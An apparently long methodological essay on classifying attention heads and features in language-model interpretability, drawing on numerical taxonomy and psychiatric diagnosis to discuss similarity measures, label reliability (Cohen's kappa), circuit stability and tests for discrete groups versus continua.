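This requires deciding which measures belong together. The correlations between them aren't enough to decide that, because a real category in Boyd's sense would also produce correlated measures. Prefix matching and copying might be correlated because training causes them to occur together, while two prefix-matching scores are correlated because they are the same test. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the measures work, which the pheneticists had hoped to do without.

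### How the formula and the algorithm change the groups

Even when the table of traits is fixed, the choice of similarity formula can reverse which units look more alike. Suppose researchers check attention heads against a list of ten categories. Heads P and Q fit one category each, but not the same one. Heads R and S fit five each and have three in common. If two heads count as agreeing on a category that neither fits, P and Q agree on eight of the ten categories and R and S on only six. If the formula ignores those categories, the similarity of P and Q is zero and that of R and S is 3/7, or 0.43.

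Gower's formula can either count or ignore joint absences, and Gower thought there was no general rule for choosing between them. For heads, there is a good case for ignoring joint absences when the characters are named categories. Most heads fit few of these categories, so counting joint absences would make nearly all heads look alike.

The choice of clustering algorithm also affects the groups. Suppose four heads have induction scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.52 and 0.76. Single linkage, which measures the distance between two groups by their nearest members, joins the heads one after another, starting with the two lowest scores. Stopping at two groups leaves the head with 0.76 on its own. Complete linkage uses the farthest members and splits the same heads into a low pair and a high pair. Average linkage gives the same split as complete linkage here, but the two don't always agree.

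### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that a complete list of characters would make these problems worse.

Suppose a predicate is any way of picking out some, all or none of a set of distinguishable heads. With four heads, there are $2^4 = 16$ predicates, because each head is either in or out. A predicate that is true of both the first and second heads can still include or leave out each of the other two, so there are $2^2 = 4$ of these. The same goes for any other pair, and with $n$ heads, any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ predicates. By this count, every pair of heads is equally similar, just as an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

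The theorem means that a classification always depends on giving some predicates more weight than others, or ignoring some altogether. This is true even of equal weighting, because somebody still chose which predicates to list. But some choices are much better than others. Knowing that a head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one helps to predict what it will do on new text, while knowing that it is either the second head or the fourth does not.

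### The critics of phenetics

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that weighting all characters equally ignored what taxonomists knew. Some characters are good evidence of ancestry and others are almost worthless, and an experienced taxonomist often knows which is which. Mayr also defined species by interbreeding, and similarity is an imperfect guide to which animals interbreed. For example, a male mallard looks very different from a female mallard, who looks a lot like the females of some other ducks.

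The philosopher David Hull doubted that anyone could describe organisms without theory. Comparing a bat's wing with a bird's involves deciding whether they are the same character. Pheneticists wanted terms to be "operational", which roughly means that a measurement procedure defines them. In *The Operational Imperative* (1968), Hull concludes that few scientific terms are completely operational or completely non-operational. "Induction head", for example, is partly operational. Anyone can compute a head's induction score, but researchers chose repeated random tokens for the test because they had a theory of what the heads were doing.

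The pheneticists replied that the evolutionary taxonomists were reasoning in a circle, since they inferred ancestry from similarity and then used ancestry to decide which similarities mattered. They thought it better to classify first and study evolution afterwards, especially for groups with few fossils. They also held that a classification based on many equally weighted characters would be useful for more purposes than one based on a few favoured ones.

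Hull had already answered the charge of circularity in *Certainty and Circularity in Evolutionary Taxonomy* (1967). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argued that taxonomists work by successive approximation, which is not circular even when similarity is their only evidence. They use a first grouping to judge which characters are informative, then use those characters to improve the next grouping.

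Gower took a position in between. He held that no weighting would be acceptable in advance for organisms unrelated to any known group, but that a first classification makes it clear that some characters are better than others. This seems right for attention heads. Interpretability researchers are in a position closer to Sneath's with bacteria than to Mayr's with birds, so it makes sense to start with equal weights and revise them after a first classification.

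Cladistics, which grew out of the work of the German entomologist Willi Hennig, replaced phenetics as the way to infer ancestry. Cladists group organisms using only shared traits that arose in the group's own common ancestor. Crocodiles look more like lizards than like birds, but their closest living relatives are birds. Crocodiles and lizards resemble each other largely because both kept old traits, while the ancestors of birds changed a great deal. Overall similarity reflects both recent common ancestry and slow change, and recording more characters doesn't separate the two.

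Numerical taxonomy did better where people wanted something other than a family tree. Sterner reports that microbiologists valued it highly, botanists moderately, and zoologists only occasionally. Cladists also kept its table of characters and its branching diagram. Sterner quotes an estimate by Brent Mishler that systematists spend 95% of their time gathering and analysing characters and less than 5% turning the table into a tree, even though most theoretical work has been about the tree. Attention heads have no ancestors in the biologists' sense, although their training history is a partial substitute.

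### What counts as one component

It is not obvious what the units of a neural network are. Researchers often use attention heads because the architecture already defines them and there are few enough to study one by one. GPT-2 small, for example, has 256 times as many neurons as heads.

Heads are not always independent units, though. The Llama-3.1 models use grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share some of their weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) found that heads in the same group often perform the same or similar operations. Counting each of these heads as a separate example of a category exaggerates the evidence for that category, much as the duplicate measure did for head B.

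A neuron is a distinct unit because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The dimensions inside an attention head are not distinct in this way, so they should not be classified one at a time. One matrix carries information into the head and another carries it out. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output exactly the same, even though it can change every dimension inside the head.

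Feature boundaries depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses for the autoencoder. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, so the number of features in a category depends partly on this choice.

A subspace, meaning a set of directions, is useful when a component does several jobs or when a job needs more than one direction. For example, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* describes five heads in GPT-2 that pass on the position of the token they attend to. When the current token is held fixed, 90% to 99% of the variation in their output lies in the subspace that the model uses for position. But there are infinitely many subspaces, and a search through enough of them will find one that seems to fit almost any description, so a subspace found by searching needs to be tested on new data.

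The choice of unit also limits which measurements are possible. Neurons have no attention patterns, so a category defined by attention patterns can contain only heads. If a claim is supposed to be about a function rather than heads, it should still hold when the unit changes.

### Attention patterns, weights and ablation

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information on particular inputs, but not what the head does with that information or how the head would behave on other inputs.

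MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), the method that Elhelo and Geva introduced, looks for a head's function in its weights, without running the model. It uses three matrices. $E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_{VO}$ determines what information the head moves, and $U$ turns vectors into logits. Their product

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

has one entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it attends to token $s$.

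To find out whether a head maps countries to their capitals, MAPS takes a list $D$ of pairs such as (France, Paris). It then computes the fraction of pairs in which the capital is among the $k$ highest entries in the country's row:

$$\phi(M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\right]$$

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 such relations in six models. They set $k$ to 10 for most relations in the models with smaller vocabularies and to 25 in the Llama models. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score reached 15%, a cut-off they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. Some heads reached the cut-off for more than one relation.

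MAPS avoids the bias that comes from choosing particular texts, but it covers only what a head writes, not where it attends, so it can't distinguish an induction head from any other head that copies. It also treats the input as a bare token, although by the middle layers the residual stream contains a lot of other information. It works only for words that are single tokens.

The estimates from the weights match what the heads do fairly well when the model runs. Elhelo and Geva gave Llama-3.1 8B prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. For the relation between countries and capitals, the MAPS scores correlated with these results at 0.85. For the relation between words and their last letters, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, but only 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Some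 heads evidently do different things in different contexts, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

Ablation instead tests whether the model needs the heads for a task. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest scores for countries and capitals, accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. Removing random heads only lowered accuracy at naming capitals to 95%. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "bigger" for "big", cut accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but it also cut accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%, so those heads also matter for other tasks.

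Other heads can make up for a missing one, so MAPS and ablation can disagree without either being wrong. This is a reason to keep the two kinds of measure separate instead of averaging them into one similarity. For example, a researcher could group heads using only attention and weights, then check whether the groups predict the effects of ablation. This is a stricter test than checking for a high cophenetic correlation, because the ablation results weren't used to form the groups.

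### A survey without labels

*Attention Mean Fields* (2026) comes closer than most work to a survey of heads with no category in mind. It starts from each head's average behaviour. Using about two million tokens of web text, the researchers recorded how much attention each common token pays to each other token on average, and what information the head moves from each. From these averages they predicted the head's output, given only which tokens are present. A head's score is its average departure from the prediction:

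$$\bar S = \operatorname*{mean}_s\left[1-\cos(\bar z_s, \hat z_s)\right]$$

Here $\bar z_s$ is the head's actual output when the current token is $s$, averaged over contexts, and $\hat z_s$ is the predicted output. Before computing the cosine, the researchers subtract the part of each output common to all tokens. A high score means the head responds to something about the context other than which tokens it contains.

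The researchers ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by this score, which does not use the induction test. Three heads with induction scores of 0.90 or more ranked 9th, 15th and 17th. The top 20 also included five of the 11 name mover and backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found, when one or two would be expected by chance.

The ranking only partly recovers the induction heads. The eight heads ranked above the first induction head all had induction scores of 0.02 or less, and several of them deal with position. L5H1, which the paper calls a known induction head, isn't in the top 20, even though its deviation rose more than any other head's when the researchers gave the model repeated passages. L5H1 may have ranked low because ordinary web text seldom repeats long passages.

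Previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads rank lowest. They perform different functions, but both follow such regular rules that their average behaviour predicts them well. The score therefore groups these dissimilar heads together and separates the previous-token heads from the induction heads that depend on them.

The researchers also split each head's deviation into two parts, one from unusual attention and one from unusual content at the tokens it attends to. Among the top 20 heads, the induction heads deviate mostly in attention and the name movers mostly in content. But these two measures don't reliably classify heads by function. L7H10, with an induction score of 0.90, has values of 0.15 and 0.10, and L6H8, with an induction score of zero, has 0.15 and 0.11, so any clustering on the two measures would put them side by side.

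A second experiment used a similar deviation to choose FV heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared the ten heads with the largest deviation on each of six tasks with the ten that activation patching selected. The two lists shared only two or three heads. For antonyms, both lists produced function vectors that worked well, with accuracies of up to 79% for deviation and 82% for patching. For capitals, the heads chosen by patching reached 91%, while those chosen by deviation reached 1%. Deviation did better for translation into French, with 38% against 10% for patching. In GPT-J, the lists shared four to seven heads, so the effect of the choice of measure also depends on the model.

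## Assigning labels and checking that they are repeatable

After scoring every head, a researcher has to turn the scores into labels, usually by choosing a cut-off. Someone who repeats the work might label different heads. There are four main ways to check whether a label is repeatable, and a label can pass one and fail another.

| What changes | How to run the check | What disagreement suggests |
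|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Score the same heads on a fresh sample of prompts | The score is noisy, or heads behave differently on different text |
| Rater | Ask another person or model to label the heads without seeing the first set of labels | The instructions leave too much to judgement |
| Operational definition | Use a different test that is meant to detect the same category | The tests measure different things |
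| Threshold | Raise and lower the cut-off without changing the scores | Many heads lie close to the cut-off |

A second rater matters when a person or a language model makes a judgement, for example by looking at attention patterns, but adds little when code computes the score.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran the other three checks on the 1,088 attention heads of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. They gave each head one of four roles, depending on where it attended during a copying task. "Previous token" heads attended one token back, "BOS sink" heads to the very start of the text, "induction" heads to a matching earlier token, and "diffuse" heads to no clear target. On fresh samples of inputs, 77% to 87% of the labels stayed the same. Halving or doubling the cut-offs changed 7% to 35% of them. Switching to a different definition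 of induction left 86.9% of heads with the same role.

These figures sound fairly good, but they mean little without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of cases on which two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each label kept its frequency within each set. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

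Suppose that two tests each mark 10% of heads as induction heads (an invented figure) and agree on 86.9% of all heads. By chance, both would mark 1% of heads (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave 81% unmarked (0.9 × 0.9), so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.869 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.27. Out of 1,000 heads, each test marks 100, but only about 35 of these are the same heads. A test that never marked any head would agree with either test on 90% of heads.

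The same thing happens with real diagnoses. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues, 2020) compared two interviews with each of 60 people. Twelve people met the criteria for social anxiety disorder at one interview and eight at the other, but only four met them at both. Because 44 people met them at neither, raw agreement was 80% while kappa was only 0.29. For anxiety disorders as a group, raw agreement was slightly lower, at 78%, but kappa was 0.55. More people had some anxiety disorder, so less agreement was expected by chance.

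Kappa tends to be lower for rare categories even when the raters make mistakes at the same rate, and it cannot reach 1 if one test marks more heads than the other. It is therefore best to also publish how many heads each test marked and how many both marked.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The 86.9% in the invented example comes from Makou and colleagues, but it describes agreement on all four roles, not on induction alone. Judging by how common each role was, chance agreement on the four roles is about 47%, so kappa is roughly 0.75.

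Agreement on the induction label is much worse. In the sequence "A B … A", the default induction score used by Makou and colleagues measures attention from the second A to the first. The standard definition, from Olsson and colleagues, requires attention to B, the token after the first A. The percentages Makou and colleagues report for each model imply that about 27 heads met the default criterion, while 100 showed the standard pattern. Even if all 27 were among the 100, kappa would be only 0.40.

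Agreement on induction heads could be much lower than the overall 86.9%. That figure means that about 143 heads changed role, and the two induction lists have only 127 entries between them, so the lists could have no heads in common.

Most of this disagreement probably arises because the two criteria apply one name to two functions, not because of noise. Wang and colleagues would call a head that attends to the first A a duplicate-token head. Makou and colleagues point out the difference, and they have evidence, independent of both scores, that favours the standard definition. Heads with the standard pattern had stronger links through their weights to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did, as expected from the known induction mechanism.

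The two halves of the standard definition, prefix matching and copying, also select different heads. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, which cuts each score at the top 5%, the number of heads that pass both tests is enough to calculate the agreement between them:

| Model | Heads | Heads that pass both tests | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 7 | 91% | 0.09 |
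| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | 15 | 93% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 5 | 91% | 0.10 |

The two scores are meant to measure different properties, so the low kappas do not show that either score is unreliable. But dropping the copying test, as many papers do, can change a paper's conclusions. The sycophancy study identifies "opinion heads", which carry an opinion the user has stated. In the Mistral model, five of the 20 opinion heads pass the prefix-matching test, but none passes the copying test. Using prefix matching alone, the researchers would have concluded that a quarter of their opinion heads were induction heads.

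Different definitions of a category can agree in simple cases. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) examines a two-layer model in which the induction score identifies two heads. Sorting the tokens associated with each head by the pattern they belong to identifies the same two. Comparing the methods in a large model, where many heads have intermediate scores, would be more informative.

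A second measure can help rule heads out, even if it cannot label them by itself. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes from a head's weights how strongly its attention depends on position. In four models, this measure correlated with the induction score at between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads were always among the 7% to 30% of heads with the lowest values. But most heads with low values are not strong induction heads, so the paper treats a low value as necessary but not sufficient for induction.

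### Thresholds and forced choices

When no cut-off is clearly right, a researcher can report results for several. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablates the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, then the top 3%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be about 10 and 31 heads, so two thirds of the larger group would lose the label under the stricter cut-off. If ablating each group had similar effects, the choice of cut-off would matter less.

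Some rules make labels unstable by allowing each head only one label. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares a head's attention to the target of each of six classes with a uniform baseline. It puts the head in the class with the highest ratio if that ratio is over 30, and uses a stricter cut-off of 50 when choosing induction heads to ablate. If a head had ratios of 40 for induction and 38 for duplicate tokens, a slightly different sample of text could reverse the order and change the label, even though the head's behaviour had barely changed. Giving each head a separate yes-or-no label for each category avoids this problem.

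### A statistical procedure for labelling heads

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure that allows several labels per attention head. They studied a version of BERT, a Google language model, with 144 heads. They objected that earlier researchers had used a different score for each role and had averaged scores over many inputs without checking how much the scores varied.

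Each role has an "attention sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The local sieve contains the current token and those up to two places away. The syntactic sieve contains tokens that are grammatically related to the current one. The delimiter sieve contains the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of sentences, and the block sieve contains the tokens in the same sentence as the current one.

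The sieve bias is the average attention that a head pays to tokens in the sieve, divided by the average attention it pays to all tokens. For a current token $t$ in an input $I$ with sieve $S$, it is

$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\alpha(t,s)}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t' \in I}\alpha(t,t')}$$

where $\alpha(t,s)$ is the attention from $t$ to $s$, and $|S|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of tokens in the sieve and the input. A head that spreads its attention evenly gets a sieve bias of 1 for every role.

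Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four language tasks and computed the sieve bias on 1,000 inputs from each. For each head and role, they tested the null hypothesis that the mean sieve bias is 3 or less. With a sample mean $\bar\beta$, a standard deviation $s$ and $N$ inputs, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

The test was one-tailed because only a mean above 3 counts in favour of the role. A head got the label if the p-value was below 0.05. Each role had its own test, and many heads passed more than one.

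This procedure improved on comparing averages. Pande and colleagues show a head that fails the test despite an average sieve bias of at least 3, because its scores vary so much between inputs. The procedure also puts all the roles on one scale, although the scale is less uniform than it looks.

Attention weights sum to 1, so the sieve bias equals the share of attention on the sieve multiplied by $|I|/|S|$. In an input of 30 tokens, a head must put half its attention on the five tokens in the local sieve to reach a bias of 3. In an input of 100 tokens, it needs only 15%. A head could therefore be labeled "local" just because a task has longer texts.

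Pande and colleagues report block heads in all three tasks that use pairs of sentences, but no head should be able to reach the threshold of 3 for this role. If an input has two sentences and a head attends only within the current one, its sieve bias averages exactly 2 over all the tokens in the input, leaving out special tokens, however long each sentence is. They may have combined the scores of individual tokens differently, or counted padding as part of the input.

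They chose 3 because it was the smallest whole number above the mean score of about 2.8. They also argued that it produced clear results, since only 1.8% of the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95.

But most p-values fall near 0 or 1 whenever the sample is large enough. Suppose every head's scores have a standard deviation of 1, an invented figure. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.032, so the p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.95 only if the sample mean is within about 0.05 of the threshold. Now suppose the heads' means are spread evenly from 0 to 6, with no groups. About 1.7% of the p-values would fall in the middle range, almost the same as the figure Pande and colleagues found. With only ten inputs per head, about 17% would.

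The pile-up shows that, for most heads, 1,000 inputs are enough to tell whether the score is above or below 3. It does not show that heads fall into distinct types, which would require looking at the distribution of the scores themselves. It also does not support the choice of 3 as the threshold, since 2.5 or 4 could produce much the same pattern.

Testing 144 heads for four roles on four tasks took about 2,300 tests, and Pande and colleagues don't mention correcting for that number. In the worst case, with every true mean exactly 3, about 115 tests would come out significant by chance. But a correction would probably have changed few labels. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) would raise the sample mean needed in the invented example from 3.05 to 3.13, which would matter far less than moving the threshold from 3 to 4.

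### Repeatable diagnoses that can still be wrong

Psychiatrists have also tried to make their labels more repeatable by writing explicit rules. Aftab's *You Aren't In The DSM* describes a 1949 study in which three clinicians agreed on a specific diagnosis only 20% of the time and on the broad category of disorder 45% of the time. In a 1971 study by Robert Kendell and colleagues, American and British psychiatrists diagnosed eight patients from videotaped interviews. For some of the patients, most American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, while most British psychiatrists diagnosed manic depression, a personality disorder or a neurotic illness. A study in only one country could have found good agreement and missed this difference.

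Doctors disagreed partly because the definitions were vague. The 1968 edition of the DSM described anxiety neurosis as "anxious over-concern extending to panic", often with physical symptoms. In 1980, DSM-III introduced lists of symptoms with rules about how severe they must be and how long they must last. The current criteria for generalized anxiety disorder, for example, require excessive worry on most days for at least six months, along with at least three of six listed symptoms. According to Aftab, this approach made it easier for doctors to agree. The early percentages cannot be compared with later kappas, so they don't show how much agreement improved.

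Even with explicit criteria, some psychiatric diagnoses remained hard to repeat. Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, its developers ran field trials that measured how often a second assessment gave the same diagnosis as the first. In *DSM-5: a collection of psychiatrist views*, Seemüller lists kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common psychiatric diagnoses.

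But in the study by Hoyer and colleagues, major depression had a kappa of 0.77. They used a computer-assisted interview, which leaves less to the interviewer's judgment, and their participants may also have been easier to diagnose. A category's reliability therefore depends on how the labels are assigned and who is being labelled. A kappa for "induction head" should be reported with the test, model and inputs used to obtain it.

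Even a very reliable diagnosis can group together people with different illnesses. The Robins and Guze validators did not converge for some diagnoses, including schizophrenia. Aftab explains that studies of relatives suggested a broad spectrum of conditions, while patients' outcomes suggested a narrower illness.

*Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (Fried, 2026) compares DSM categories to fish. People can probably agree on which animals in an aquarium are fish, but fish are not a single branch of the evolutionary tree. Lungfish are more closely related to cows than to many other fish. Clearer instructions for recognising fish would improve agreement without revealing this. Similarly, a perfectly repeatable induction score could group heads that produce similar attention patterns by different mechanisms.

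### Names written by language models

Sparse autoencoders find too many features for people to describe by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. Researchers usually score a description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. In simulation scoring, a model reads the description and guesses the feature's activation on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. In detection scoring, a model uses the description to pick out the passages where the feature is active.

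Both methods can expose a description that is wrong or too vague, but neither checks whether another model, given different examples of the same feature, would write an equivalent description. The writer and the judge may also share blind spots, as psychiatrists trained in the same country did.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written and human names for concepts in training text, a task similar to naming the features an autoencoder finds. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped the tags into clusters, had a model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts.

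Much of the quality control also relied on language models. The same model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote the tags, judged whether the clusters were coherent, and named the clusters. When a language model rated how relevant the tags were to their passages, 97.5% of the tags passed, but passing required a score of only 2 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues recognised that one model might give a meaningless cluster a fluent name and another might approve it, so they also ran a study with people.

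Nine people looked at lists of words that were unusually common in passages about each of 100 concepts. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% a 1 or 2. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) |
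|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 |

In paired comparisons, the model's name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the model had seen 50 to 100 tags from the cluster, while the people had seen only the list of words. Still, this is good evidence that the model's names usually make sense to people.

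Agreement between ratings is weaker evidence that the names themselves are repeatable, because two different names can fit the same words. "Dog breeding" and "pet care", for example, might both get a 4. A more direct test would have two models name the same feature from separate samples of text, then ask people to use each name to predict which new passages activate it. Kappa between the two sets of predictions would show whether the names mean the same thing in practice. The models should also be able to answer "no clear concept", since otherwise they will name noisy features too.

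### How much circuits vary

Some labels depend on a component's place in a circuit, the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task. Name mover heads, for example, are named for their role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced. Automated methods for finding circuits estimate how much each connection matters on many prompts, average the results, and keep the most important connections. If the circuit changes between runs, labels based on it will change too.

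Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how repeatable such circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The importance of a connection varied considerably from one prompt to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the mean. With a commonly used fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

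The study compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Across repeated resamples of the same set of prompts, in which some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, the index averaged 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, the index was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80), perhaps partly because each resample contains fewer distinct prompts than a new dataset of the same size.

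Changing the method had a larger effect. On the task of working out who received the drink, two methods found circuits of six and nine connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that shared only one connection. Both circuits matched the full model poorly, each giving a different answer on 69% of inputs. But the overlap was also small on a task about choosing a later year, where the circuits matched the model about 80% of the time. One circuit had 28 connections and another had 10, and they shared three.

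Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that reduces the variation caused by resampling. It also finds that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the model itself, and a better method would not remove it.

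Circuits can also differ in their parts and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each kind of input, each from a separate sample of prompts. In the largest Pythia model they studied, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three. Yet the circuits worked about as well on one another's test prompts as on their own. The extraction method sometimes returned a slightly different circuit even when they reran it with identical settings.

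Some researchers recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. Head labels could be checked in a similar way, by scoring heads on several samples of text and publishing how often each head gets the label. A head that qualifies as an induction head in every sample is a much safer choice for an experiment than one that qualifies in half of them.

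## Testing whether components form separate groups or a continuum

A label can be perfectly repeatable even if it divides a continuum at an arbitrary point. For example, anyone with a tape measure can pick out the people over 180 cm, but there is no gap in height between them and everyone else.

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, proposed that a diagnosis is valid only if it meets one of two conditions. A diagnosis defined by symptoms needs a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning that few people have symptoms between those of the disorder and those of neighbouring disorders, or between the disorder and health. A diagnosis defined by something more basic, such as a gene, needs a clear difference in kind at that level. Huntington's disease meets the second condition because a person either has the abnormal gene or doesn't.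 A diagnosis can still be valid if there are intermediate cases, as long as they are uncommon. For example, some people have the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only some of their cells, but they are rare compared with those who have it in all of them.

By this standard, even schizophrenia did not yet count as valid. Most attempts to find zones of rarity had failed, although Kendell and Jablensky add that few researchers had done suitable studies. They also point out that a disorder can run in families without being a separate entity, just as height runs in families but varies continuously.

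A category without clear boundaries can still be useful. Kendell and Jablensky treat validity as all or nothing, but usefulness as a matter of degree that depends on the purpose. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, for example, helps a psychiatrist predict how a patient will fare but is of little use to a criminal lawyer.

The category "induction head" would meet the first condition if few heads had intermediate scores for prefix matching and copying, and the second if induction heads used the output of previous-token heads in a way that other heads don't. The second condition may be no easier to meet, because the connections between heads may also vary by degree.

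### Clustering algorithms always return clusters

K-means, a common clustering algorithm, places a chosen number of centres, $k$, among the data. It assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It divides the units into clusters even when the data contain no separate groups.

Researchers often judge the result by its silhouette score. For each head, $a$ is the average distance to the other heads in its cluster, and $b$ is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. The head's silhouette is

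$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the whole clustering is the average over all heads. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of clusters. But suppose that a large number of heads have scores spread perfectly evenly from 0 to 1. K-means with two clusters will cut them at 0.5, and the silhouette score will be 0.63.

A null model shows what score to expect without groups. One way to build it is as follows:

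1. Cluster the real heads, choosing $k$ by a fixed rule, and record the silhouette score.
2. Calculate the average of each measure and the covariance matrix, which describes how much the measures vary and how they vary together.
3. Draw the same number of artificial heads from a single multivariate normal distribution with those averages and covariances.
4. Cluster the artificial heads by the same rule, including the choice of $k$, and record the score.
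5. Repeat the last two steps many times and see how often the artificial heads score as high as the real ones.

The artificial heads have the same spread and correlations as the real ones, but no groups. Step 4 has to repeat the choice of $k$ because picking the best of several values raises the score.

A score far above the null may only mean that the real data don't follow a normal distribution, so it doesn't prove that there are separate groups. Splitting a single normal distribution down the middle gives a silhouette score of about 0.55. The evenly spread heads, which scored 0.63, would therefore clearly exceed this null in a sample of a thousand, even though they have no gap.

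### Why two peaks are a poor test

It is tempting to skip all this and look for two peaks in a histogram. But two groups often produce only one peak. Take two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, mix them in equal parts, and put their means a distance $D$ apart. There is a dip at the midpoint only if the curve bends upwards there, which requires

$$D > 2\sigma$$

Even above that distance, the dip is easy to miss. At $D = 2.5\sigma$, the midpoint is only 13% lower than the peaks. If 1,024 heads were sorted into bins $0.25\sigma$ wide, the bins at the peaks would contain about 54 heads each and the bin at the dip about 47. Chance alone would change each count by about seven.

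Small groups are even harder to see. If 2% of heads form a group whose mean is three standard deviations above the mean of the rest, the histogram has a slightly thicker tail but no second peak.

A histogram can also have two peaks when the heads don't form two groups. Suppose each head divides its attention between the induction target and one other token. If the head's raw score for the target is $z$ higher than its score for the other token, the softmax function gives the target an attention weight of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. When $z$ is normally distributed across heads with mean zero and a standard deviation above $\sqrt{2}$, the weights have two peaks, because the softmax turns large differences in score into weights near 0 or 1. Plotting the score differences as well would show only one peak.

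### What "the top 2%" means

Many component scores probably have a long tail, with most heads near zero and a few much higher. Selecting the top 2% of such a distribution produces a group that looks impressive whether or not a gap separates it from the other heads.

Suppose that the scores of 1,024 heads follow an exponential distribution, which falls away smoothly and has no groups. The top 2% is about 20 heads, and their average score is more than five times that of the rest. But about seven of them score within 10% of the cut-off, and about ten other heads score less than 10% below it.

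Comparing the top heads with random ones can't show whether heads form separate groups or a continuum. In Wu and colleagues' test, masking the top retrieval heads did much more damage than masking random ones. A continuum would also explain this result, because the random heads mostly come from its low end.

Masking heads in bands, such as ranks 1–20, 21–40 and 41–60, would be more informative. If the heads form a continuum, the damage should shrink gradually from band to band. A sudden drop between two heads with similar scores would suggest a boundary. Psychiatrists have run a version of this test, looking for a sudden change in outcome or heritability as symptoms get worse.

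### How taxometric methods work

The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues began developing taxometric methods in the 1960s to test ideas such as his suspicion that a distinct group of people is vulnerable to schizophrenia. These methods use the relationships between several measures to detect groups, including groups that overlap too much to produce two peaks. *Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2021) recommends measures on which the groups' means differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations, well below the two needed for separate peaks.

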